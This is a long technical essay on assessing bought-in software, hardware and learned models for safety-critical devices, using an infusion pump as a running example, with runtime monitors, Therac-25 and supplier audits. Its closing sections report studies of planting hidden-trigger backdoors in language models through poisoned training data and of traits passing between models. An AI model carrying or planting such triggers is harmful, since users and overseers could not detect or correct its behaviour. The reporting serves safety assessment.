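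Even with memory protection, a faulty task can use so much processor time that the dose calculation runs late. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes two defences. The operating system can measure each task's processor time and compare it with an expected figure, or it can give the safety software the highest priority. Both defences depend on the operating system, which may itself be SOUP. A separate processor for the safety software avoids this dependence but adds cost, and the two processors may still share a power supply.

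### Duplicates, checks and interlocks

Identical copies of a component share its design mistakes, as on Ariane 5. Diverse duplicates come from different developers to reduce this risk, but the developers often make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

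A buyer of SOUP may not know whether two products share code. Several suppliers' operating systems contained the IPnet library, so a pump maker could have bought two of them for diversity and received the URGENT/11 flaws in both.

Plausibility checks compare a value with what is physically possible or with other measurements. If the pump's motor is working unusually hard while the pressure sensor reports no change, either the sensor or the motor has a problem. This check might catch a sensor whose firmware has frozen on an old reading, which would pass a simple range check, but it would miss a sensor that always reads slightly low.

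A watchdog timer acts when a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, stops. If one part of the program sends the heartbeat while another part is stuck, the timer doesn't detect the problem. Bishop and colleagues also suggest feeding the software test inputs during operation to reveal lock-ups. For example, the pump could regularly send a dummy setting through the library and check that it arrives.

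An interlock outside the computer can work even if every program in the pump has failed. The circuit that cuts power to the motor needs to measure only the motor's speed. But it can prevent only the dangers its designers anticipated, and its limit has to be high enough for every legitimate treatment, so it may allow a rate that is safe for saline but could be fatal for a strong painkiller.

### The Simplex architecture

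Sha and colleagues designed Simplex so that industrial firms could install new or third-party control software without trusting it. Simplex has an untrusted controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler trusted controller as a fallback, and a monitor that switches control between them. The team demonstrated it with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. Audience members could insert any bugs into the control software while it was running, and the system's control of the pendulum never got worse.

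The monitor has to check only whether the fallback could still rescue the system after each command, not whether the command is the best one or even a correct one. It must therefore often act before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit anything but which no controller can save.

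To state the condition formally, let x be the state of the system, such as the car's position and speed, and let A be the set of states that break no safety rule. If the fallback takes over in state x, let φ(t, x) be the state t seconds later. The fallback can recover from every state in the set

S = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

The monitor needs some time to notice a problem and switch. Let Δ be the longest such delay, and let R(x, Δ) be all the states that the system could reach within Δ, whatever the untrusted controller commands. That controller may stay in charge only while

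R(x, Δ) ⊆ S

In other words, every state that the system could reach before the switch takes effect must be one from which the fallback can recover.

Suppose that the pump's patient can tolerate no more than 0.5 ml of a drug beyond the ordered dose, and that the fallback is to stop the motor. The pump can deliver up to 1,200 ml an hour, or a third of a millilitre every second. If e is the excess already delivered and Δ includes the time the motor takes to stop, the condition becomes:

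e + Δ/3 ≤ 0.5

If the pump has delivered no excess so far, it has 1.5 seconds to detect and stop a runaway motor. A monitor that checks once a second is fast enough if the motor takes 0.3 seconds to stop. Once the excess reaches 0.07 ml, the monitor has to stop the motor immediately. A physical restriction that limits the motor to 120 ml an hour raises the available time to 15 seconds, which makes it much easier for the monitor to stop a runaway in time.

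Working out S is the difficult part for more complicated machines. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but they usually have to settle for a smaller region that they can prove safe, so the monitor takes control earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at every step, which requires more computing power and an accurate model of the machine.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The team calculates many small safe regions in advance for several fallback controllers, and the monitor selects the ones that fit the current conditions. In tests with a wheeled robot, the system stayed safe when the team injected faults. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than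 a tenth of the time available.

If the machine itself breaks, the calculation may no longer apply. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so a fallback designed for the undamaged system may not work. A pump with a sticking valve might take far longer to stop than the 0.3 seconds assumed above.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. This is a sensible use of field history, because the simpler controller's long record reduces the amount of proof needed for the complex one.

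### When nobody can verify the fallback

Simplex still requires a trusted fallback, and the buyer of a closed control system may have no means of verifying one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each recovery plan before the system needs it. At every step:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
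2. A backup controller adds a series of commands that should bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. A trusted decision module simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan it approved.

A plan is "permanently safe" if the system never breaks a safety rule, either while following the plan or while repeating its last command forever afterwards. A command is "recoverable" if a permanently safe plan exists from whatever state it leads to. Both conditions must hold under every disturbance that the model allows, such as a gust of wind.

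The system is provably safe because the module always holds a safe plan. It starts with a permanently safe one, and after each step it either keeps the rest of that plan, which is still safe, or replaces it with another that has passed the same test. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense. Safety doesn't guarantee useful operation, however, because a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe.

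Mehmood and colleagues tested the black-box method on simulated F-16 fighters that had to cross a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of one another. The backup controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the method kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while the method kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

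Those results show that the logic works in simulation, but a real aircraft would differ from the model. The proof also assumes that the decision module has accurate data on the system's current state, so a faulty sensor could lead it to approve a dangerous plan. The simulation could also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a computer simulating fifteen aircraft one after another could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If time ran out, the module would safely use its stored plan, but it would override the main controller more often. Jäger and colleagues see the same timing risk on the small computers inside machines.

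For the pump, the black-box method adds little, because stopping the motor is simple enough to verify directly. It is more useful for a machine that cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft.

### An aviation standard for parts with no pedigree

Standard F3269, first published by the standards organisation ASTM in 2017, applies Simplex-style protection mainly to unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), explicitly covers commercial parts with "no pedigree", including those whose source code is unavailable. It gives the example of car components with a long service history that do not meet aviation standards.

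The design surrounds the untrusted component with four kinds of trusted component. An input manager checks incoming data, for example rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function is in control, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must be wide enough for the aircraft to complete its recovery before reaching the outer limit.

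The aircraft may operate only where the protection works. If D(M) is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D(R) the set in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, then the permitted conditions are:

D = (D(M₁) ∪ D(M₂) ∪ …) ∩ (D(R₁) ∪ D(R₂) ∪ …)

At least one monitor and one recovery function must therefore cover each operating point. The formula leaves out timing. A monitor might detect a problem while recovery is possible, but the aircraft might leave the recoverable region before the recovery starts. Under a separate requirement, designers must account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

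In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, explain that the protective parts need the same level of assurance as the function they protect would have needed. Run-time protection therefore moves the burden of proof to parts that may be smaller and that the maker can develop with full records. It can also make upgrades easier, including urgent security patches, because the maker can change the untrusted part without repeating as much of the certification. But the standard warns designers not to use such protection to compensate for a poor component.

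### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. ASTM uses it as an example of the architecture, with the pilot as the untrusted function. A pilot's licence is a kind of pedigree, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

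Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved.

The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the list of rescues is too short to confirm this. Even 11 successes in 11 emergencies would support a prevention rate of only about 76% or higher, at 95% confidence. A list of rescues also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

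The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and only their third that it prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a rescue would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single false rescue would probably make pilots switch the system off. Nurses could likewise switch off a dose limiter that often stopped the pump without reason.

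Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. It therefore checks its supporting systems and will not act if one has failed, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without Auto GCAS.

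### The pump's arithmetic

Suppose that the pump's networking library causes a dangerous dose command 10⁻³ times an hour, or about once every six weeks of continuous use. A separate dose limiter stops all but one in a thousand of these commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose reaches the patient at a rate of:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Proving it by testing the complete pump would take the 4.6 million failure-free hours calculated earlier. A small company could instead test the parts separately, which takes about 4,600 failure-free hours for the library and 4,603 successful interventions in a row for the limiter.

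Now suppose that 1% of the library's dangerous failures also disable the limiter, perhaps by overloading a processor that they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If λ is the rate of dangerous commands, q the chance that a working limiter misses one, and β the share of failures that defeat both parts, the combined rate is:

λ × [β + (1 − β) × q] = 10⁻³ × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

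The pump is now eleven times more dangerous and just misses even SIL 1. A better limiter would hardly help:

| Failures that also disable the limiter | Hourly rate if the limiter misses 1 in 1,000 | Hourly rate if it misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

Testing cannot easily establish the share of common-cause failures. To show that it is below 0.1%, the maker would have to observe about 4,600 dangerous failures of the library, none of which disabled the limiter. At 10⁻³ failures an hour, this would take 4.6 million hours, as long as testing the complete pump. Fault injection cannot establish the share either. The maker therefore has to argue for independence mainly from the design, for example from its use of separate processors, power supplies and sensors.

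The limiter can depend on the label-reading model in a way that is easy to overlook. The safe rate depends on the drug, so the limiter needs the name of the drug in the bag. If that name comes from the model, one misread label could make the pump accept the wrong bag and the limiter apply the wrong limit. Taking the limit from the doctor's order would not protect the patient either, because the order lists the drug that should be in the bag. The pump needs another way to identify the bag, such as a barcode scanner or a check by a nurse.

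### What the argument needs

The calculation is valid only if the monitor has a safety limit it can check. A monitor can easily compare motor speed with a limit, but no simple limit identifies a misread drug name. The monitor must also be independent of the component and have time to act. A limiter that checks every five seconds would be too slow for the pump with a 1.5-second margin, however reliable it was.

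The last requirement is a safe fallback, which for an infusion pump depends on the drug. Stopping a painkiller for a few minutes is usually tolerable, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can be dangerous. For such a drug, the fallback might be to continue at the last verified rate and call a nurse. This requires a trusted record of that rate and a motor controller that works without the library. Monitoring a learned model raises further problems, especially in finding a limit to check.

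The monitor can also break unnoticed, because it seldom has to act. If the limiter's circuit fails once in 10,000 hours on average and the pump tests it every 20 hours, the circuit will be out of order about one-thousandth of the time, which alone uses up the allowance of one miss in a thousand.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. Leveson and Turner investigated the accidents in a 1993 study.

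The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The main danger was firing the strong beam without the target in place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL reused software from its earlier machines in the Therac-25 but left out some of the hardware protection and relied on software instead.

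In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas in 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. When that happened, the machine fired the strong beam with the equipment set up for electrons. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it only blew fuses.

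The Therac-20's safe operation was therefore evidence that the software and the interlocks were safe together. Removing the interlocks invalidated that evidence, even though the faulty code had not changed. An engineer who counted the Therac-20's hours towards a proven-in-use argument would also have had to count each blown fuse as a possible dangerous software failure.

The Therac-25 had a checkable limit and a safe fallback, since it could measure the beam and switch it off. But many of its safety checks were not independent, because the computer that controlled the treatment also performed them. The strong beam also overwhelmed the radiation detectors during an overdose, so their readings were too low. A massive overdose took less than a second, which left the operator no time to react.

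AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software faults. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. After the accidents, AECL added an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single faulty pulse.

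## How is hardware of unknown origin assessed?

Hardware wears out, and its maker can measure how fast. Suppose a manufacturer runs 77 pressure sensors in an oven at 125 °C for 1,000 hours. Heat speeds up many of the processes that destroy electronics, so each hour in the oven counts as several hours of normal use:

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the process depends on temperature. With a commonly assumed E of 0.7 electronvolts and normal use at 55 °C, the acceleration is about 78, so the 77,000 sensor-hours in the oven count as about 6 million hours of use. If no sensor fails during the six-week test, the arithmetic for failure-free runs gives an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at 99% confidence, which is within the SIL 2 range.

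Chips also have design mistakes, which testing in an oven doesn't reveal. Early copies of Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because five entries were missing from a table built into the chip. Chips can also contain functions that their buyers don't know about. In March 2025 Tarlogic, a Spanish security company, reported 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip found in over a billion devices. Tarlogic first called them a backdoor, then withdrew the word. The chip's maker said that they were debugging commands and that nobody could trigger them by radio.

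A buyer may also receive a counterfeit part, or one that the supplier has changed without notice. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warned in 2015 that a supplier might replace a conventional sensor with a "smart" one, which contains a microprocessor and firmware, without the user realising.

### Commercial-grade dedication

The nuclear industry has a detailed procedure, called commercial-grade dedication, for accepting parts that were not designed for nuclear use. American plants must normally buy safety equipment from suppliers that follow federal quality rules called Appendix B. The industry developed the alternative in the late 1980s because analogue instruments were becoming obsolete and many suppliers had left the nuclear market, as the IAEA's *Solutions for cost effective assessment of software based instrumentation and control systems* (2002) explains. The buyer,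 or a specialist firm, gathers enough evidence to treat an ordinary commercial product as equivalent to one made under those rules.

The fullest account for digital devices is EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996), from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Engineers define what the part must do for safety, the conditions it will work in, and what it must never do.
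2. They analyse how it could fail and what each failure would do to the plant.
3. From this they list the critical characteristics, which are the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function.
4. They set an acceptance limit for each characteristic and verify all of them, using one or more of the four methods below.
5. They record the evidence and their judgements, and reassess the part whenever it or its use changes.

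| Method | What the buyer does | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Measures and tests the delivered parts | How carefully the developers worked |
| Survey of the supplier | Examines the design, the development process and the control of changes | That a particular delivered part matches the design |
| Source verification | Watches the supplier make or test the parts on order | The quality of software that already existed |
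| Performance record | Reviews how the part and its supplier have done elsewhere | Behaviour in conditions that earlier users never met |

Most critical characteristics of a metal bracket or a circuit breaker are physical, such as size, or concern performance, such as opening time. Digital devices add a third group, which EPRI calls dependability. It includes design quality, handling of internal errors and control of firmware versions. Inspection and testing alone usually can't verify these, so many digital devices need tests, a supplier survey and a performance record together. The survey team often has to go past the distributor to the company that wrote the firmware.

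Dedication can confirm that a product is good but cannot improve it, so a product with a critical shortcoming may be impossible to dedicate at any price. Whether a product is dependable is also a matter of judgement. EPRI accepts that a product may be good enough even if its developers skipped some formal steps, provided that a similarly qualified engineer would reach the same conclusion from the records. This is a reasonable check on carelessness, but engineers with the same training may overlook the same problems.

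### A worked example and later rules

In EPRI's simplest example, a plant replaces two analogue meters in its control room with digital ones. The new meter shows one value, has no configurable software and controls no equipment. Thousands are in use in other industries. The latest model, which changed only the faceplate, has been in use for about a year. The plant buys three, tests the accuracy, range and response time of each, and checks what the display does when the signal or power fails. A laboratory tests a sample for resistance to electrical interference, and the plant inspects the rest to confirm that they match the sample.

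The plant decides it doesn't need a supplier survey, which is sensible because engineers can thoroughly test the meter's single function, and especially because operators can infer the same value from other instruments. But without a survey, the plant knows little about how the supplier controls its firmware. It therefore records the firmware revision number of the tested meters and reopens the assessment if a later delivery has a different one. This check works only if the supplier changes the number whenever it changes the firmware.

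Hardware approved for one use is not automatically approved for another. A meter that responds fast enough for a display may be too slow for an automatic shutdown, and installing the same meter throughout a plant can remove the diversity that backup systems depend on. Repairs are another risk, because a supplier may load new firmware while fixing an unrelated fault.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted EPRI's digital guideline since 1997. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) warns against confusing dedication with qualification. Qualification shows that a design can withstand conditions such as heat or an earthquake, and its results help engineers choose the critical characteristics. A plant that relied on dedication for qualification as well could end up with equipment that nobody had properly qualified.

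In November 2022 the NRC (2022) endorsed guidance that lets a plant use a SIL certificate under IEC 61508 as evidence of dependability instead of surveying the supplier itself. This spares small suppliers repeated visits from different customers, but all those customers then depend on one assessor's work.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, goes further for plants that copy a design already built and operated. These plants could follow quality rules based on an international standard, and the NRC might no longer need to oversee their suppliers. The argument is that inspectors would already have checked the parts and factories for the original plant. That argument is weaker for commercial electronics, because a supplier can change a chip or its firmware between one plant and the next.

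### When the maker will not share its design

Manufacturers of smart sensors often refuse to show nuclear customers how the sensors were designed. They want to protect trade secrets, and may fear that an assessor will find faults. Nuclear plants also buy too few sensors to have much influence over the manufacturers.

British assessors divide the evidence into two parts. "Production excellence" concerns how well the manufacturer worked, usually measured against IEC 61508, and any gaps call for compensating evidence. "Independent confidence building" consists of tests and analysis by people outside the manufacturer. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, whose members include the British regulator, adopted a similar approach in its 2015 guidance. It added a recommended scale for access to source code, which does not apply in Germany:

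- If the sensor may fail on more than 1 in 100 demands, the plant may not need the code.
- At 1 in 100, the plant should obtain and analyse the code. If the maker refuses, the plant must show that it tried, and that no simpler or already approved sensor would do. It can then rely on statistical testing. The last resort is to combine different sensors, each with a weaker reliability claim.
- At 1 in 1,000, the plant must analyse both the code and the circuits.

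Choosing a simpler device can save much of this work. One sensor that the nuclear industry examined had 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for Fieldbus, a digital communication system. A version with a plain electrical output could avoid 86% of the code, as long as the manufacturer had removed the communication software and not just switched it off.

### The pump's pressure sensor

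The infusion pump's maker could apply the same steps to the pump's pressure sensor, which must detect a blocked tube. The limits below are illustrative.

| Critical characteristic | Acceptance limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Approved model and firmware revision | Inspect every delivery |
| Accuracy | Within 2 kPa of a reference gauge, from 0 to 150 kPa | Test every sensor |
| Response time | New reading within 0.1 seconds | Test every sensor |
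| Lost power or signal | Pump sounds an alarm | Cut each connection during a test |
| Frozen reading | Pump sounds an alarm within a second | Replay an old reading to the pump |
| Interference | Accuracy unchanged near hospital equipment | Laboratory test of a sample |
| Dependability | Controlled firmware changes, prompt fault reports, good record in similar use | Survey the developer and review the history |

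Testing every sensor against a gauge catches any that always read slightly low, which the pump's plausibility check would miss. The test doesn't catch sensors that drift after two years in use, so hospitals would also have to recalibrate the sensors regularly.

If the developer refuses a survey, the pump's maker can still test the sensor statistically. To show at 99% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 blockages, the maker needs it to detect 459 simulated blockages in a row. A rig that blocks a tube once a minute would finish in under eight hours. Showing that the sensor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about ten times as long, or a little over three days.

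Nuclear regulators would still want to see the code at 1 in 1,000, even though the test is short. A rig can repeat the same easy blockage thousands of times without putting the firmware into an unusual state, so the maker would need to vary the temperature, the starting pressure, the speed of the blockage and the time since the sensor was switched on.

Another option is to use two different sensors. If each misses 1 blockage in 20 and they fail independently, both miss only 1 in 400. But two brands may contain the same sensing chip or firmware and so fail together. The nuclear guidance recommends auditing both manufacturers to check this, which is difficult when they have already refused to answer questions.

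### Aircraft and cars

DO-254, the aviation guidance for electronic hardware published in 2000, works best for chips that an aircraft supplier designs itself. The buyer of a commercial processor can't obtain the design records that DO-254 calls for. Europe's aviation regulator addressed this problem in 2020 with AMC 20-152A, and the US regulator issued matching guidance in 2022.

For the more critical functions, the equipment maker identifies which commercial devices are complex. It selects them and tracks changes to them through a controlled process, and reviews the device manufacturer's errata, which are published lists of known faults. It also defines a usage domain, meaning the functions, settings and limits within which it will use the device, and verifies the device there. At the highest levels of criticality, it must protect against accidental changes to critical settings. Much like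 the IEC 62304 approach to software, this method uses evidence about the portion of the chip in use instead of knowledge of the whole chip, and it depends just as heavily on the supplier's own list of faults.

On processors with several cores, programs can also slow each other down because the cores share memory and internal connections. A dose calculation might take 2 milliseconds when it runs alone and 9 when another core is moving camera images. AMC 20-193, published in 2022, calls these shared paths interference channels. The equipment maker has to find them, limit their effects and show that each program still finishes on time. Engineers can deliberately overload only the shared parts they know about, so an undocumented chip may have interference channels that they never test.

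The car industry's ISO 26262 sorts existing hardware by how well an outsider can understand it. Class I covers simple parts such as resistors, which need only ordinary quality tests. Class II covers parts with a few operating modes that engineers can analyse from the data sheet, and the standard's examples include a fuel-pressure sensor. The maker evaluates these parts by analysis and testing. Microprocessors belong to class III, because nobody can find their systematic faults without knowing how the manufacturer designed them. The standard's preferred approach is for manufacturers to develop such parts under ISO 26262 from the start. The pump's sensor would fit class II if its firmware only corrects and reports the pressure, but a sensor with 100,000 lines of communication software would be hard to keep in that class.

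### Graphics processors and AI accelerators

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, which makes them useful for learned models such as the pump's label reader. They are also among the hardest parts to assess, because manufacturers publish little about the rules that set the order in which a GPU runs tasks. Without these rules, engineers can't easily calculate the longest time a task might take. Amert, Otterness and colleagues (2017) worked out many of them for one small GPU in *GPU Scheduling on the NVIDIA TX2*, by running test programs and watching the order in which they finished. Such tests provide useful evidence, but a new chip or driver may follow different rules.

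Processors can also give wrong answers without reporting an error. In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor that correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142 but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³. The mistake made files disappear from a database. Google engineers reported the same year that they found a few such faulty cores in every several thousand machines. GPUs have the same problem. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent data corruption, a count that leaves out any errors nobody noticed.

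In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same language models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud company had removed from service for silent data corruption. Most individual errors were small, but the models drifted towards different final weights, and training sometimes became briefly unstable. A supplier could therefore deliver a learned model that a faulty chip had altered during training, and the buyer's checks of its own hardware would not reveal it.

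During use, a program can check some calculations cheaply. Learned models spend much of their time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. If C is supposed to equal A × B, and s is a row of ones, then:

s × C = (s × A) × B

For tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, ordinary multiplication takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about a million, plus some additions. A single wrong number in C will make the equation fail, unless the error is small enough to be mistaken for rounding. The check can't detect a number that was already wrong in A or B. Running the calculation on two separate chips covers more kinds of error but doubles the hardware, and both chips would still share any design fault.

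Some manufacturers now develop processors for safety work, with error-correcting memory and built-in self-tests. In January 2025 Nvidia announced that DriveOS 6.0, the operating system for its car computers, conformed to ASIL D, although the certificate had not yet been released. Like Red Hat's certificate, such an assessment has a limited scope, so the pump's maker could not apply it to an ordinary Nvidia GPU.

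### Counterfeit and altered chips

Most counterfeit chips are real chips sold under false descriptions. Criminals remove old chips from discarded circuit boards, or sand off a chip's markings and replace them with those of a better part. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had bought 16 military-grade parts from internet sellers, and none was genuine. Sellers filled four of the orders even though the part numbers did not exist.

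| Inspection | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope and solvents | Sanding, reprinted markings, previously soldered pins | Careful relabelling |
| X-ray | Wrong or missing chip inside the package | A different design of similar size and shape |
| Electrical test over the full temperature range | Low-grade parts sold as high-grade ones | A used chip with little life left |
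| Opening the package | The maker's marks on the chip itself | Changes too small for the microscope |
| Comparing firmware with a trusted copy | Altered firmware | Changes to the circuits, or firmware that the chip won't let anyone read |

A deliberate change to the circuits is much harder to find. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the original layout files. They detected 37 of 40 planted changes, and the three they missed were in the chip with the smallest features. The buyer of a commercial sensor has no layout files to compare with and would detect considerably fewer changes.

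Opening a chip also destroys it, so buyers can open only a sample. If 2% of a large batch is counterfeit and the pump's maker opens ten chips, there is an 82% chance that all ten will be genuine. The maker would have to open 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Buying directly from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor is cheaper and probably more effective, but buyers lose that option once the manufacturer stops making the part, which is when many turn to unfamiliar sellers.

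## Is a bought-in learned model the same kind of component?

The pump's label-reading model meets IEC 62304's definition of SOUP as clearly as the networking library does. But a buyer of a learned model lacks two kinds of knowledge, and development records would supply only one.

The model's origin is unknown if the buyer can't tell what data and earlier models the vendor used, how the training worked or what has changed since. Its function is unknown if nobody can say what it will do with an untried input. Good records would largely establish both for the networking library. A specification states what the code should do with each kind of message, and an engineer can trace any output to the lines that produced it. Even perfect records would establish only the origin of the label reader.

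### Why training records leave the function unknown

To train a label reader, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gives it photographs of labels paired with the correct drug names. After each batch of photographs, a program changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The training data gives the correct answers only for these photographs, so many different sets of weights would produce the right name for all of them but different names for other labels.

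In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained the same kinds of model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored about equally on ordinary tests but differed on harder ones. For example, models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A buyer with the training records would have had almost identical documents for each model.

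Some developers publish nearly everything about a model's origin, but this doesn't necessarily make its output predictable. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo language models, yet the only practical way to find out how OLMo will respond to a new prompt is to run it. By contrast, anyone can calculate the output of a formula with three fitted coefficients for any input, even if the engineer who wrote it left no notes.

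Origin still matters for a large model, because some faults are easier to prevent during training than to find afterwards. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger phrase. The number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

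A model can also inherit traits from an earlier model through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared when both models came from the same starting model and largely vanished otherwise. Knowing the second model's ancestry might therefore have warned a buyer of a risk that reading the lists would not have revealed.

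### The case for treating models as SOUP

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) argued that a third-party model is SOUP whether it is a library that the maker builds into its program, a service that the product calls over a network, or data that the program loads as it runs. A maker could easily overlook the last form, because a file of weights doesn't look like software.

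Under their proposal, the pump's maker would list the model as a software item and apply the integration tests and risk analysis that IEC 62304 already requires for SOUP. The vendor's documentation should also describe at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions based on its outputs. If the vendor can supply validation data, the maker should run it on the finished product. This could reveal that the pump's camera delivers red and blue in the opposite order from the training photographs.

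The proposal is practical because device makers already have SOUP procedures and auditors know how to check them. Its weakness is that it relies on the vendor for documentation, and Stirbu and colleagues don't explain what a maker should do if the vendor refuses to provide it.

The way a model is supplied also matters. A maker that holds the weights can keep the exact file it tested. A maker that uses a service has only a model name and login details, and the vendor can change the model without changing the name. Models that continue to learn during use are even harder to keep as tested. Stirbu and colleagues point out that recording the version of such a model doesn't keep its behaviour constant, because copies that receive different data will diverge.

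### The reply that ordinary SOUP controls are too weak

St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues call pre-trained models "a special kind of SOUP" in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*. They argue that current standards, which require no more control over such a model than over any other bought-in component, overlook bias in the training data, planted data, and differences between the original task and the medical one.

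One of their examples is a language model that its developers had already adapted to Swedish clinical notes. Another team used it to find harmful drug reactions in patient records. It reached an F1 score of about 0.8 only after further training and more hand-labelled examples. F1 combines the share of the model's alerts that were right with the share of real reactions it found, with a maximum of 1. Training on medical data had therefore not prepared the model for a different medical task.

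The mismatch is clearest in IEC 62304's check of published faults. The check works for a library because the supplier can locate and correct each listed fault. If the label reader misreads one label in 500, there may be no faulty line of code and nothing specific to list. The vendor can retrain the model, but St John Lynch and colleagues warn that a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so the next version may misread labels that the current one reads correctly.

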